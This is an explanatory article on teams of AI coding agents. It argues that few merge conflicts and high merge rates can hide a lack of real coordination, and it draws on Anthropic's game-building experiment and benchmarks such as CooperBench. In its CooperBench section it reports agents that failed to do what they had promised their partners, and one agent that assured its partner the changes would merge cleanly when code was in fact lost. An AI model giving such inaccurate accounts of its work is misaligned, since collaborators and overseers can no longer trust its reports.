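# Conflict avoidance mistaken for coordination in teams of AI agents

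## What is the difference between avoiding conflict and coordinating?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. It reads files, writes code, runs commands and acts on the results. Developers now often have several agents work on one software project at the same time. Such a group is called an agent team, or a swarm if it is large. It is easy to measure how often the agents' changes conflict and what fraction of those changes are merged into the project's main version. A team whose agents coordinate will tend to have few conflicts and a high merge rate, but so will a team whose agents have unrelated tasks, or one in which every agent stays in its own files and nobody works out how the files should fit together.

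*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that two of Anthropic's newer Claude models got most of their changes into a shared game project, "but only by hardly working together at all". Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the agents' pieces needed each other, which the reported figures don't show.

### A shop with two agents

Suppose two agents build an online shop. One writes the code that calculates the total a customer sees before paying, and the other writes the code that produces the invoice. Taxes seldom come out in whole pennies, so both pieces of code have to round the same way. Otherwise the invoice may show a different total.

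The shop's files are in a repository. The glossary of GitHub, a widely used service for hosting software projects, compares a repository to a project's folder that also stores every file's revision history. Each agent works on a branch, a parallel version of the repository that it can change without affecting the main version. When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that a collaborator accepts or rejects. If the collaborator accepts, Git, the usual version-control program, merges the branch by applying its changes to the main version. The merge rate is the fraction of pull requests that are merged.

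Git can merge most changes automatically because they are in different files or on different lines. But if two contributors change the same line in different ways, or one edits a file that the other deletes, Git can't safely pick a version. This is a merge conflict, and GitHub blocks the pull request from being merged until someone resolves it. Projects also run tests, short programs that call a piece of the code and check that the result is correct.

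The remaining terms concern how pieces of code relate to each other and to the people or agents who wrote them. A dependency is a relation in which one piece of code works only if another behaves as expected. The invoice depends on the price calculation in this sense, even if neither file mentions the other. An interface is whatever two pieces must agree on to work together: the names of functions, the format of the data and, in the shop, the rounding rule. Ownership is the share of a file that one contributor wrote or changed, and the file's owner is the contributor with the largest share. (GitHub's own term "code owner" means something else, a person whom GitHub automatically asks to review changes to a certain part of the code.)

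Tucasi, a British software vendor, has a help page on how rounding can make a customer's booking confirmation and invoice show different totals. A customer books ten sessions at £11.31 each, plus 20 percent tax. The confirmation adds up the sessions first, which gives £113.10, then adds £22.62 of tax for a total of £135.72. The invoice calculates the tax on each session separately and rounds it from £2.262 to £2.26, so each session costs £13.57 and ten cost £135.70, two pence less than on the confirmation.

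Neither calculation is a mistake. *Rounding on invoices and rounding at retailers*, a manual page from the UK tax authority, HMRC, lists several rules a business may follow, including rounding down to a tenth of a penny and rounding to the nearest penny or half penny. Two agents that both try to round to the nearest penny can still get different results, because programming languages treat exact halves differently. JavaScript's standard rounding function turns 2.5 into 3, as a post in Python-Dev's *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior* shows. Python's turns it into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, according to documentation that Storchaka (2018) quoted in reply to a bug report. A 5 percent tax on a 50-pence item is exactly 2.5 pence, so if the price page used JavaScript and the invoice used Python, they would differ by a penny.

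### Four runs of the same project

In one of the four runs, two agents edit the same existing line of code, which rounds money. The price agent changes it to round the total of an order, and the invoice agent changes it to round each item. The first pull request merges and the second hits a merge conflict. The conflict is useful, even though it makes this run look like the worst of the four, because it shows the two incompatible rules side by side and somebody has to look at them before the work can continue.

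If the second agent instead builds the shop's contact page, where no money appears, the two agents have nothing to discuss. They work in separate files, both pull requests merge without a conflict, and the shop works, although the agents never exchanged a word. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three set-ups on nine scripted scenarios, including one with unrelated tasks like these: no coordination, a detector that warned agents about clashing edits, and a planner that scheduled the work to prevent clashes. All three succeeded on the scenario with unrelated tasks. The uncoordinated agents succeeded only on that scenario, whereas the planner succeeded on all nine.

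In the next run, the second agent works on the invoice again. Each agent writes its own rounding code in its own file, and neither asks what the other has done. The price agent's test checks that ten sessions cost £135.72, the invoice agent's test checks that they cost £135.70, and both tests pass. Git finds no overlapping lines, so both pull requests merge, and the customer sees a total of £135.72 but receives an invoice for £135.70.

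This run differs from the last one by one exchange. Before writing any code, the invoice agent asks which rule the price calculation follows, and the price agent answers that it adds up the order and rounds once at the end. Both agents then keep to their own files as before, both pull requests merge, and the totals match.

| Run | Does one part depend on the other? | Merge conflicts | Pull requests merged | The shop |
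|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | 1 | 1 of 2, until someone decides | Unfinished |
| Independence | No | 0 | 2 of 2 | Works |
| Withdrawal | Yes | 0 | 2 of 2 | Totals differ by 2p |
| Coordination | Yes | 0 | 2 of 2 | Works |

Except for the collision, the runs all have the same merge rate and no conflicts. Ownership is also the same, since every agent in these runs wrote the whole of its own file. An observer with only these numbers could not distinguish the shop that overcharges by two pence from the two that work.

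### Why separate files are only part of coordination

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities" and notes that where there is no interdependence, there is nothing to coordinate. The agents in the contact page example neither coordinated nor failed to, because their work was not interdependent.

Their survey also helps explain why conflict avoidance is easily mistaken for the whole of coordination. Malone and Crowston listed several sorts of dependency, each with its own remedies. When activities need the same limited resource, it can be shared by taking turns, bidding for it or dividing it up in advance. When one activity produces something that another must be able to use, the remedies include agreeing on a standard or asking the users what they need. The price agent and the invoice agent have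 both sorts of dependency. The files are a shared resource, and dividing them up manages that dependency. The rounding rule is a dependency of the second sort, which dividing up the files does nothing to manage. An agent that keeps out of its colleague's files is therefore coordinating, but it hasn't managed the dependency that determines whether the totals match.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction, based on experiments with pairs of coding agents. It separates spatial coordination (who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (what the code on those lines should do). In one case, two agents had to extend the same function in Jinja2, a Python library that fills in text templates. One agent was to add a case-sensitivity option, off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages and more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and edit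 ranges, but never confirmed the default. The second agent reported it as on, the first did not correct it, and the pair failed the task. Across the study, letting agents send messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. It comes from 2025 models, the strongest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had instructions that they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should agree on exact line ranges, but no comparable instruction to agree on values or behaviour. Agents that then talked about line ranges were, to some extent, doing what they were told, so the result doesn't prove that agents cannot discuss anything else.

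Later work found the same gap with a newer model. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs of tasks by how they relate. Non-interacting tasks are like the price calculation and the contact page. Contradictory tasks require incompatible changes to the same code, as in the collision, though a careful author can still satisfy both. Complementary tasks, like the price and the invoice, are separately useful but have to share an interface. In their example of a complementary pair, a lookup function returns a list, but the code calling it needs a dictionary, which is a different data structure. The two edits merge cleanly and the program breaks. In 53 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's failures on complementary tasks, the edits merged cleanly but differed on a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data.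 Git compares text, so it misses these mismatches, which are usually called semantic conflicts (*Comparing static analyses for improved semantic conflict detection*, 2026).

Nobody has a good figure for how often this happens in ordinary work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a case similar to the shop. One worker makes a price service faster by keeping recent prices in memory, and another adds a function that updates many prices at once in the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict. But after a price drops from 100 to 80, the service still returns 100, because the new function never clears the stored copy. Xia and colleagues built tasks that contain such a trap, and agents that could not see the other change fell into it in 97 percent of runs. On pairs of real changes to Django, a large web framework, they found one case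 in 834 runs, but human reviewers had already accepted those changes, and the review had probably made them compatible. The 97 percent result shows that the mechanism is real, but neither result measures how often it occurs in a team of agents whose work no one has yet reviewed.

### What counts as withdrawal

From here on, "withdrawal" means that agents both keep to separate files although their parts depend on each other and leave the interfaces between those parts unsettled. Working in separate files with a settled interface is an ordinary and good division of labour. Leaving an interface unsettled inside a shared file is a different failure, and the Jinja2 pair is an example, since both agents were working on one function. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a clearer candidate for withdrawal, which it classes as a missing interface contract. The coding tool Kimi Code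 had to reconstruct a Python library, and it assigned the implementation to some sub-agents and the tests to others, in separate files, without giving them a complete shared description of how the functions should behave.

Agents can settle an interface with or without messages. A human or a planning agent can fix the rounding rule before the work starts, one agent can read the other's code and follow it, or both can call the same rounding function. A team that sends no messages may therefore have coordinated thoroughly. The Jinja2 messages show that a team can also exchange many messages and settle very little.

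Withdrawal does not always produce a broken program. Two agents that run on the same model may well choose the same rounding rule independently. When Anthropic asked a group of such agents to write short fiction, with no guidance on the subject, several gave their first story the same title. If a shop's totals come out right in this way, the agents have still withdrawn and were lucky. The totals may become wrong if someone later replaces one of the agents with a different model or changes the rule in one file. A team can also coordinate partially, for example by settling thirty of its forty interfaces and leaving ten to chance.

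The term describes what agents do and doesn't imply that they intend to deceive. The invoice agent may not know that a price agent exists, may be unable to see the other branch, or may have instructions to avoid conflicts above all, but the two-pence difference remains in each case.

An observer can tell withdrawal from independence only by checking the code to see whether one agent's part relies on another's. Coordination differs from withdrawal in whether anyone settled the interface between the parts. Evidence of this may appear in messages, specifications or shared functions, or only when someone runs the two parts together and compares the totals.

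## What happened when teams of Claude agents built a game?

The game project mentioned at the start was one of several experiments on groups of agents that Anthropic published on 13 August 2026. In another, 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws, and an agent that missed a flaw did little harm to the others' work. The researchers also wanted a task in which agents depend on each other. They chose building a game because the parts of a large software project come to rely on one another as it grows.

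### The task and the teams

Each team had to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game for the web browser. Players of such a game read about their surroundings and can wander where they like. It needs many interfaces. Suppose one agent writes the combat and another writes the shop where players buy weapons. Both have to use the same name for a sword and the same scale for its damage, or a player may pay for a sword that does nothing in a fight. (This is only an illustration, since Anthropic doesn't describe how the teams divided up the game.)

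Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The agents shared a forum for messages and a code repository. Each run lasted 12 hours and used a team of between 10 and 80 agents. The researchers repeated the project with five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5. Sonnet, Opus and Mythos are separate lines of models, and a higher number marks a later version. Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five.

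The researchers also tried three prompts. The baseline told the agents to form teams and work with each other. Another listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The last appointed one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. Anthropic reports that the choice of prompt made little difference. The published charts average over the prompts, so they don't show whether, for example, a CEO helped the largest teams and slowed down the smallest. As Anthropic describes them, the prompts dealt only with who works with whom. A prompt that also specified how the parts of the game should fit together might have made more difference.

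Agents that run on the same model can also have more trouble dividing up work because they are so similar. In an early version of the experiment, the agents all started at once, and 18 out of 30 created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version worth releasing, and a game loop is the cycle in which a program reads the player's input and updates the game. Judging by the name, these 18 agents had all set out to write the same first piece.

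### Which teams merged their work

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the worst at merging. In the 80-agent runs, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, or about eleven and twelve per agent, and few ever closed. The agents worked in the same files, but their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Larger teams merged a smaller fraction of their pull requests, and the fraction fell steeply for these two models. This may be partly because an agent in a larger team has more teammates whose edits might conflict with its own. It has nine in a team of ten and 79 in a team of 80. An agent that keeps to its own files avoids these conflicts at any team size.

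Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests. Anthropic writes that they "solved" the problem, using quotation marks because the median agent kept very high ownership of each of its files and so had little to conflict over.

Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with work in shared files. How much code its agents shared is less clear. In the main text, Anthropic calls Sonnet 5's code sharing "relatively high", but the text description of the chart reads "code sharing stayed low for all". These can both be true if Sonnet 5's score was low but higher than the others'. The exact values appear only in the chart, so the claim that Sonnet 5 shared more than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview is better supported than any claim about how much more.

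The models that were better at other tasks did not share more either. Mythos Preview found 266 security flaws in the 45-agent search and Opus 4.8 found 41, but the two behaved alike in the game project. Sonnet 5 did something neither of them did, and Anthropic does not explain why. Since only one model behaved this way, the cause could be its training, its age or something else about it.

### Code sharing as a formula

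Anthropic defines an agent's code sharing on a file as the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is the average over its files, weighted by the proportion of each file that the agent wrote itself. Anthropic gives no formula, so the one below is an interpretation of this definition.

Let p be the agent's share of a file, from 0 to 1. The other agents then wrote 1 − p of it, and the file's weight is p. Multiplying the two for each file, adding up the results and dividing by the total weight gives:

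code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) ÷ Σ p

Σ means "add up over all the files the agent worked on". For example, if an agent wrote all of one file and a tenth of another, the first file contributes 1 × 0 = 0, because nobody else wrote any of it, and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dividing 0.09 by the sum of the weights, 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, gives about 0.08. The table shows this agent and two others.

| What the agent wrote | Σ p(1 − p) | Σ p | Code sharing |
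|---|---|---|---|
| All of one file and a tenth of another | 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Half of each of two files | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A tenth of each of five files | 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The formula matches Anthropic's description of both ends of the scale. A score of zero means the agent never touched a file it shared with others, and the formula gives zero only if p is 1 for every file. A score close to one means the agent mostly made small contributions to files it didn't own, and the formula likewise requires small shares for a high score.

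The formula can also be written as 1 − Σp² ÷ Σp. If an agent has the same share p of every file it worked on, its score is therefore 1 − p, however many files there are. The agent in the last row would score 0.9 with one file or with fifty. When several agents contribute equally to every file, their scores rise with the number of agents. Two agents would each score 0.5, ten would score 0.9 and eighty would score almost 0.99. A score of 0.5 in a team of 80 could therefore come from agents that work closely in pairs and never touch any other pair's files.

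File size has no effect on the score. Suppose an agent writes all of a 10-line settings file and half of a 1,000-line file. Nearly all of its code is in the shared file, but the settings file has twice the weight, so the score is 0.25 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.17. Anthropic's wording might also mean that a file's weight is the proportion of the agent's own code that it contains, in which case the same agent would score 0.49. The two readings give the same scores, including those in the table, if all the files are the same length.

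An owner's score barely changes when the owner makes a small edit elsewhere, even if the edit is important. In the shop with the two-pence discrepancy, suppose the invoice agent writes the whole invoice file and then corrects the rounding rule in the price agent's file, changing one line out of 200. The correction makes the totals match, but the invoice agent's score rises only from 0 to 0.005. If the invoice agent instead calls the price file's rounding function without editing the file, the totals also match and the score stays at 0.

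By contrast, an agent that owns nothing gets a high score almost automatically. If one agent writes 90 percent of a file, another writes the other 10 percent, and neither works on anything else, the first scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.9. An agent that only corrected spelling in other agents' files would score close to 1, whether it was trying to help or to raise its score.

Anthropic reports the median agent's score in each run, so a small change in how many agents work alone can change the result a lot. In a team of 80, if 41 agents write all their files alone, the median is zero even if the other 39 share everything. If 39 agents work alone and the other 41 score 0.5, the median is 0.5, the same as if every agent had scored 0.5.

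Anthropic's definition also leaves out two details that affect the result: who counts as the author of a line that one agent wrote and another later changed, and whether code in unmerged pull requests counts. The second matters a good deal for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose agents left most of their pull requests unmerged. Their scores could depend on whether the researchers examined only the main version of the game or also the agents' branches.

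### Sharing and the quality of the game

Every version of the game was bad. Anthropic reports that the games did not run at human speed, had inscrutable screens and controls, and were very hard to learn. It blames the models' poor taste in games and adds that the models need a lot of human direction.

This makes it impossible to tell whether code sharing helped. Sonnet 5's teams shared more, but their games were poor as well. If teams with high scores had made better games than the others, that would be some evidence for sharing, though not proof. Anthropic doesn't rank the games by model, and a ranking might not reveal much when all of them were so far from good. It also gives no result for a single agent working on the whole project, so there is no way to tell whether 80 agents built a better game than one would have.

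The faults that Anthropic lists also can't settle the question, because they are mostly design faults, and a team whose code fit together perfectly could have made all of them. A sword that works in the shop but not in a fight would be a sign of withdrawal, but Anthropic doesn't report whether or how often such faults occurred.

It is therefore unclear whether the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams withdrew or divided up the work well. They kept largely to separate files, and the parts of a game like this almost certainly depend on each other. But the agents could have agreed on names and data formats in their forum. Anthropic describes agents in the experiment as having "siloed themselves". That may well be right, but low code sharing isn't enough to establish it, because the measure doesn't account for whether the agents needed to share files.

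Sonnet 5's result is open to doubt for a similar reason. Its agents may have built on each other's code, or they may have overwritten it in turn, with every change merging cleanly because each agent started from the latest version. If one agent replaces half of another's file, the file then has two authors with equal shares, and both score 0.5 on it whether the new half improves the game or breaks it.

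### Tests of newer models

When Anthropic releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a document on the model's capabilities and safety. The 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) both describe a test of agent teams that includes a solo baseline and a score for the finished program. Neither model took part in the game experiment.

The test uses ProgramBench, a collection of tasks in which agents rebuild an existing program. They receive its documentation and a compiled copy that they can run, but they can't see the original code. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. Five agents work at the same time, each in its own copy of the repository. They can message each other and exchange code through Git. Hidden tests then check whether the new program behaves like the old one, and the score is the average fraction of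 these tests that it passes.

Five Opus 5 agents were 2.2 times as fast as a single agent at reaching a score of 0.6. For Fable 5.1, the team was twice as fast. Between the two cards, Anthropic changed how it calculates time and now counts the time an agent spends waiting for another, so the smaller speed-up doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 agents work together less well. In both cases the team reached that score sooner by using more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The highest final score came from a different arrangement, in which a lead agent started helpers and gave them instructions.

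Opus 5 teams gained far more speed on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, where Anthropic measured a speed-up of 5.6 times with five agents. We would expect this if agents can search separately but have to fit their code together. However, the two speed-ups aren't directly comparable, because the single agent in the web test had a much larger token budget.

These results show that a small team can make faster progress than one agent on a program whose parts have to work together, but not how the team does it. The cards' sections on agent teams report scores, time and tokens, but not merge rates or code sharing, so the agents may have worked in each other's files or divided up the program and worked separately. Rebuilding a program is also easier to coordinate than inventing a game, because an agent that is unsure how a command should behave can run the original,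 and the fantasy game had no original. A team rebuilding a program still has to settle how the pieces of its own code connect.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on a different part of the problem, the order in which changes merge. Four simulated users each had a faulty pull request that had to be repaired and merged before a release deadline. The agents shared one or two machines for running the projects' tests, and there wasn't time to merge everything. In one version each user had a separate agent, and the agents could talk through comments on the pull requests. In the other, a single agent served all four users.

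Some pull requests were worth more than others, so the researchers compared the value of the merged work with the value the best possible plan would have achieved. Teams of Sonnet 5 agents achieved 78 percent of the best plan's value, and teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81 percent. A single agent achieved 93 percent with Sonnet 5 and 92 percent with Opus 5. When comparing pairs of merged pull requests, the researchers found that teams had merged the more valuable one first in only 19 to 49 percent of cases, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the single agent.

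This experiment differs from the game experiment because the agents served different users and Paliskara and colleagues did not measure code sharing. They also tested only three scenarios. Still, Sonnet 5 did best in the game project, and here its teams did much worse than a single Sonnet 5 agent.

Instructions helped much more than they had in the game project. When the researchers added a lead agent, told everyone the order of priority and had the lead drop the last pull request, teams of both models reached 97 percent. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead, and so did Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last pull request. The teams seem to have lacked a shared plan more than a leader. The CEO prompt in the game experiment gave the agents a leader but left the leader to work out the plan.

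## What do merge rates and conflict counts miss?

A team's conflict rate is the fraction of pairs of changes that Git can't merge by itself. Two agents normally have to touch the same code before their changes can conflict, so the rate is the product of two factors:

conflict rate = share of pairs that touch the same code × share of those pairs that conflict

Suppose that two teams each have 100 pairs of pull requests open at the same time.

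| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that touch the same code | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Conflicts among those pairs | 10 of 40 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Conflict rate over all pairs | 10% | 2% |

Team B's conflict rate is one-fifth of team A's, but its agents conflict twice as often when they work on the same code. If they handled shared code as well as team A's agents do, the rate would be 1 percent instead of 2. Team B has few conflicts only because its agents rarely touch the same code. We can't tell from this split whether the agents have withdrawn, but the low rate is no evidence that they work together well.

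The second factor is hard to measure in a team like B because it is estimated from only four pairs. Two conflicts out of four are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent. Those four pairs may also be unusually difficult, for example because they involve a central settings file that every agent has to edit.

A conflict rate per pair of pull requests also makes large teams look better than they are. If each agent has one open pull request, a team of ten has 45 pairs and a team of 80 has 3,160. If 2 percent of pairs conflict, independently of each other, a pull request has a 17 percent chance of conflicting with at least one other in the team of ten and an 80 percent chance in the team of 80.

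### Conflicts that Git can't detect

So far, "semantic conflict" has meant any case in which Git merges two changes without reporting a conflict and the program then goes wrong. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) divides these cases into two kinds, which makes three kinds of conflict in all.

A textual conflict is one that Git reports, such as the collision over the shop's rounding line. A build conflict appears when the compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects the merged version. For example, the price agent might change a shared rounding function so that every call has to state the currency, while the invoice agent writes a new call that doesn't. The merged program then fails to compile, even though each branch compiles on its own. A semantic conflict, in the narrower sense, is one where the merged program compiles and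 runs but does the wrong thing, as with the shop's two-pence discrepancy.

The line between the last two depends on the programming language. A Java compiler would catch the missing currency. Python doesn't check such calls before the code runs, so the same mistake would appear only when a test or a customer requested an invoice.

Counts of textual conflicts are incomplete for human teams too. *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2011) found that conflicts in open-source projects were frequent and persistent, and that they appeared as failed builds and failed tests as well as overlapping edits. The journal version, *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (2013), covers nine systems with 3.4 million lines of code.

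Conflict counts can also be too high. Git reports a conflict when two contributors indent the same lines differently, even if the difference doesn't affect the program.

### How often agents' pull requests conflict

Several analyses from 2026 report conflict rates of 20 to 42 percent for real pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, but the rates have different denominators. "Agent" here means a product, such as OpenAI Codex or Devin, so two pull requests by "the same agent" may come from separate sessions with no information about each other.

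The largest analysis, *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), compares pull requests by five agents with the branches they were meant to enter. It started with 932,791 pull requests and kept the 142,652 that were still open or had closed without being merged. It left out merged pull requests because Git doesn't preserve a conflict once someone has resolved it. It could replay the merge for 107,026 of the pull requests it kept, and 29,609 of those (27.67 percent) conflicted. If no merged pull request had ever conflicted, the rate over the whole collection would be only about 4 percent. The true rate is probably higher, but nobody can recover it from the final code.

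Even when a pull request with a conflict goes unmerged, the conflict may not be the reason. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier work that attributes only a little over 1 percent of rejections to merge conflicts. A pull request can sit unreviewed while the main version changes, and this delay can cause the conflict that a researcher later finds when replaying the merge.

Xu and colleagues studied conflicts between pairs of pull requests. Of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories, 79 percent were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request. They took one such pair from each of 747 repositories and could replay 716 of the pairs. Conflicts occurred in 119 of the 601 pairs from the same agent (19.8 percent) and in 48 of the 115 pairs from different agents (41.7 percent).

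The second figure suggests that agents from different companies clash more, but the same three researchers later cast doubt on that reading. In the 60 repositories where they could compare both sorts of pair, 17 same-agent pairs and 26 mixed pairs conflicted, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Mixed pairs also made up only 0.5 percent of all the pairs that were open together.

That later comparison comes from Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*. They also built MergeGym, a benchmark for predicting, resolving and preventing conflicts between agents' pull requests. MergeGym allows rough estimates of both factors. For the first factor, 42,600 of the 577,045 pairs of pull requests that were open together (7.38 percent) changed a common file, though a third of those shared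 only files such as documentation or settings. For the second factor, they replayed 5,936 pairs that shared a source-code file and had both been merged, and 1,252 (21.1 percent) conflicted.

| Who compared what | Conflicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge: an unmerged pull request and its target branch | 29,609 of 107,026 | 27.7% |
| Xu and colleagues: two open pull requests by the same agent | 119 of 601 | 19.8% |
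| Xu and colleagues: two open pull requests by different agents | 48 of 115 | 41.7% |
| Subramanian and colleagues: two merged pull requests that share a source file | 1,252 of 5,936 | 21.1% |

Multiplying 7.38 percent by 21.1 percent gives a conflict rate of about 1.6 percent, far below the 19.8 percent in the replayed sample. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of pairs, but how the pairs were counted probably explains much of the gap. A repository with 1,000 pull requests open at once contains almost 500,000 pairs, so a few busy repositories can dominate the count. Xu and colleagues avoided this by taking one pair from each repository.

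Human figures are of a similar size, though nobody has measured humans and agents in the same way. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20 percent of merges needed manual work. The benchmark that Xia and colleagues built from human pull requests to Django gives a rough comparison for the second factor. They paired pull requests that edited a common source file, and in one representative batch they had to discard about 36 percent of the pairs because of textual conflicts. Those pull requests were not necessarily open at the same time.

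The two-factor formula also has an exception. In the replayed sample, 79 of the 167 conflicts, almost half, occurred between pull requests that changed no files in common. This happens when one branch starts from an older version of the code than the other. Suppose the invoice agent starts from Monday's version of the shop and the price agent from Friday's, and somebody else changed the tax-rate file in between. The invoice agent then edits that file too. The price agent never touches it, but its branch already contains the other person's change, so merging the two branches produces a conflict.

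To test this explanation, Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild each of the 79 pairs from a common starting version. They succeeded for 48 pairs, none of which still conflicted. They could not rebuild the other 31, so the explanation remains untested for those pairs. Anyone splitting a conflict rate into two factors should therefore count every file that differs from the branches' last common version, not just the files each agent edited. Otherwise, a conflict caused by an out-of-date branch may be counted as a clash between two agents.

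### Duplicated work

Two agents can do the same task without a conflict if they put the results in different files. In the shop, for instance, both might write a function that formats prices for display. Git merges both functions, and somebody has to make every later change to the price format in two places.

Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6 percent of them had no changed file in common, so a detector that looks only for shared files would miss those pairs. Similar titles don't prove that the work was the same, since two pull requests called "Fix typo" may fix different typos, but these pairs did share files almost three times as often as pairs in general.

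Some duplicates never reach a pull request because an agent notices that a teammate has finished first and abandons its work. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated this waste with grite, a tool that stores a team's task records inside its Git repository. The agents were scripts that picked tasks from a shared pool, and the simulation involved no language model or real code. In one arrangement, agents picked freely. In another, they had to lock a task before working on it. In the third, they used locks and also skipped any task already marked as finished. The table shows the results with 32 agents.

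| | Finished tasks that were repeats | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

A conflicting edit here means that one agent overwrote another's entry in the task records, not a merge conflict in Git. Locks cut these edits by two thirds, yet almost two thirds of the finished tasks were still repeats. A lock keeps two agents from working on a task at the same time. Once the first agent finishes and releases the lock, the second can take the task and do it again.

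Sarkar both built and tested grite, and the zero in the last row follows almost automatically from a rule that tells agents to skip finished tasks. The benefit of locks is also less stable than the table suggests. In a separate run with more competition for tasks, there were 192 conflicting edits with locks and 104 without any coordination. Real agents are unlikely to show effects of the same size, but the reason locks fail to stop repeated work doesn't depend on the type of agent.

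### Two agents, two features

CooperBench, the benchmark behind the Jinja2 example, measures conflicts and whether the code works in the same experiment. Khatua and colleagues started from real pull requests to 12 open-source libraries and wrote further features that each project might want at the same time. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. To make sure the features in each group are compatible, the researchers wrote a solution that implements all of them and passes all their tests. Pairing the features within each group gives 652 tasks.

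In each task, two agents start with separate copies of the same version of the library. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature, but the two can message each other at any time. When they finish, the researchers merge their changes and run both features' tests on the result. The pair succeeds only if both sets of tests pass. In the solo baseline, one agent implements both features.

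Avoiding a conflict takes some effort, because even the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict in 77 percent of the tasks. But the researchers didn't want trivial conflicts to decide the outcome, so if Git can't merge the changes, a script tries keeping both agents' lines. If that fails, a small language model tries to resolve what is left.

The original results are for models from 2025. A single GPT-5 agent completed 315 tasks, while a pair completed 183. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 307 and 168. Across all five models, pairs completed 46 percent fewer tasks than single agents.

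According to CooperBench's project documentation, messaging reduced merge conflicts by about 30 percent. Joint success didn't rise as a result, and the next table shows why. It gives the percentage of tasks that pairs passed with and without messages, before and after the automatic repairs.

| Model | Git only, no messages | Git only, with messages | After repairs, no messages | After repairs, with messages |
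|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.9 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

With Git alone, messages between agents noticeably helped the two strongest models. That advantage disappeared once a script or a small model repaired the merge conflicts, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that could be repaired this way. Some agents used as much as a fifth of their steps on messages.

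The agents' messages fit this explanation. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned line numbers 33 times on average, compared with 23 for pairs that had conflicts. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29 percent of tasks, compared with 52 percent for agents that didn't.

Some merges lost code without producing a conflict. In a task on Outlines, a library for controlling language model output, one agent added functions for registering filters. The other rewrote the surrounding class and assured its partner that the changes should combine cleanly. Git reported no conflicts, but the merged file lacked the new functions, and the tests failed when they tried to import them.

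Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not be there. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 percent communication broke down, for example because nobody answered a question. A rule against editing the same lines would not directly address any of these causes.

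Newer results show a much smaller gap. CooperBench (2026) published scores for GPT-5.5 in May, including scores for a new arrangement in which one agent leads, the other assists, and they share a task list and notepad.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Pairs with a merge conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | – |
| Two equal agents that exchange code through Git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 56% |
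| A lead agent and an assistant | 390 of 636 (61%) | 79% |

Two GPT-5.5 agents working as equals did about 8 percent worse than one, whereas two GPT-5 agents did 42 percent worse. Part of the improvement may come from the set-up, which let the newer agents fetch each other's code. Teams with a lead agent had the most conflicts but also the most successes, so choosing the team arrangement with fewer conflicts would mean choosing the worse one. The lead combined the assistant's changes with its own and ran the tests again, which took about two minutes in a typical task.

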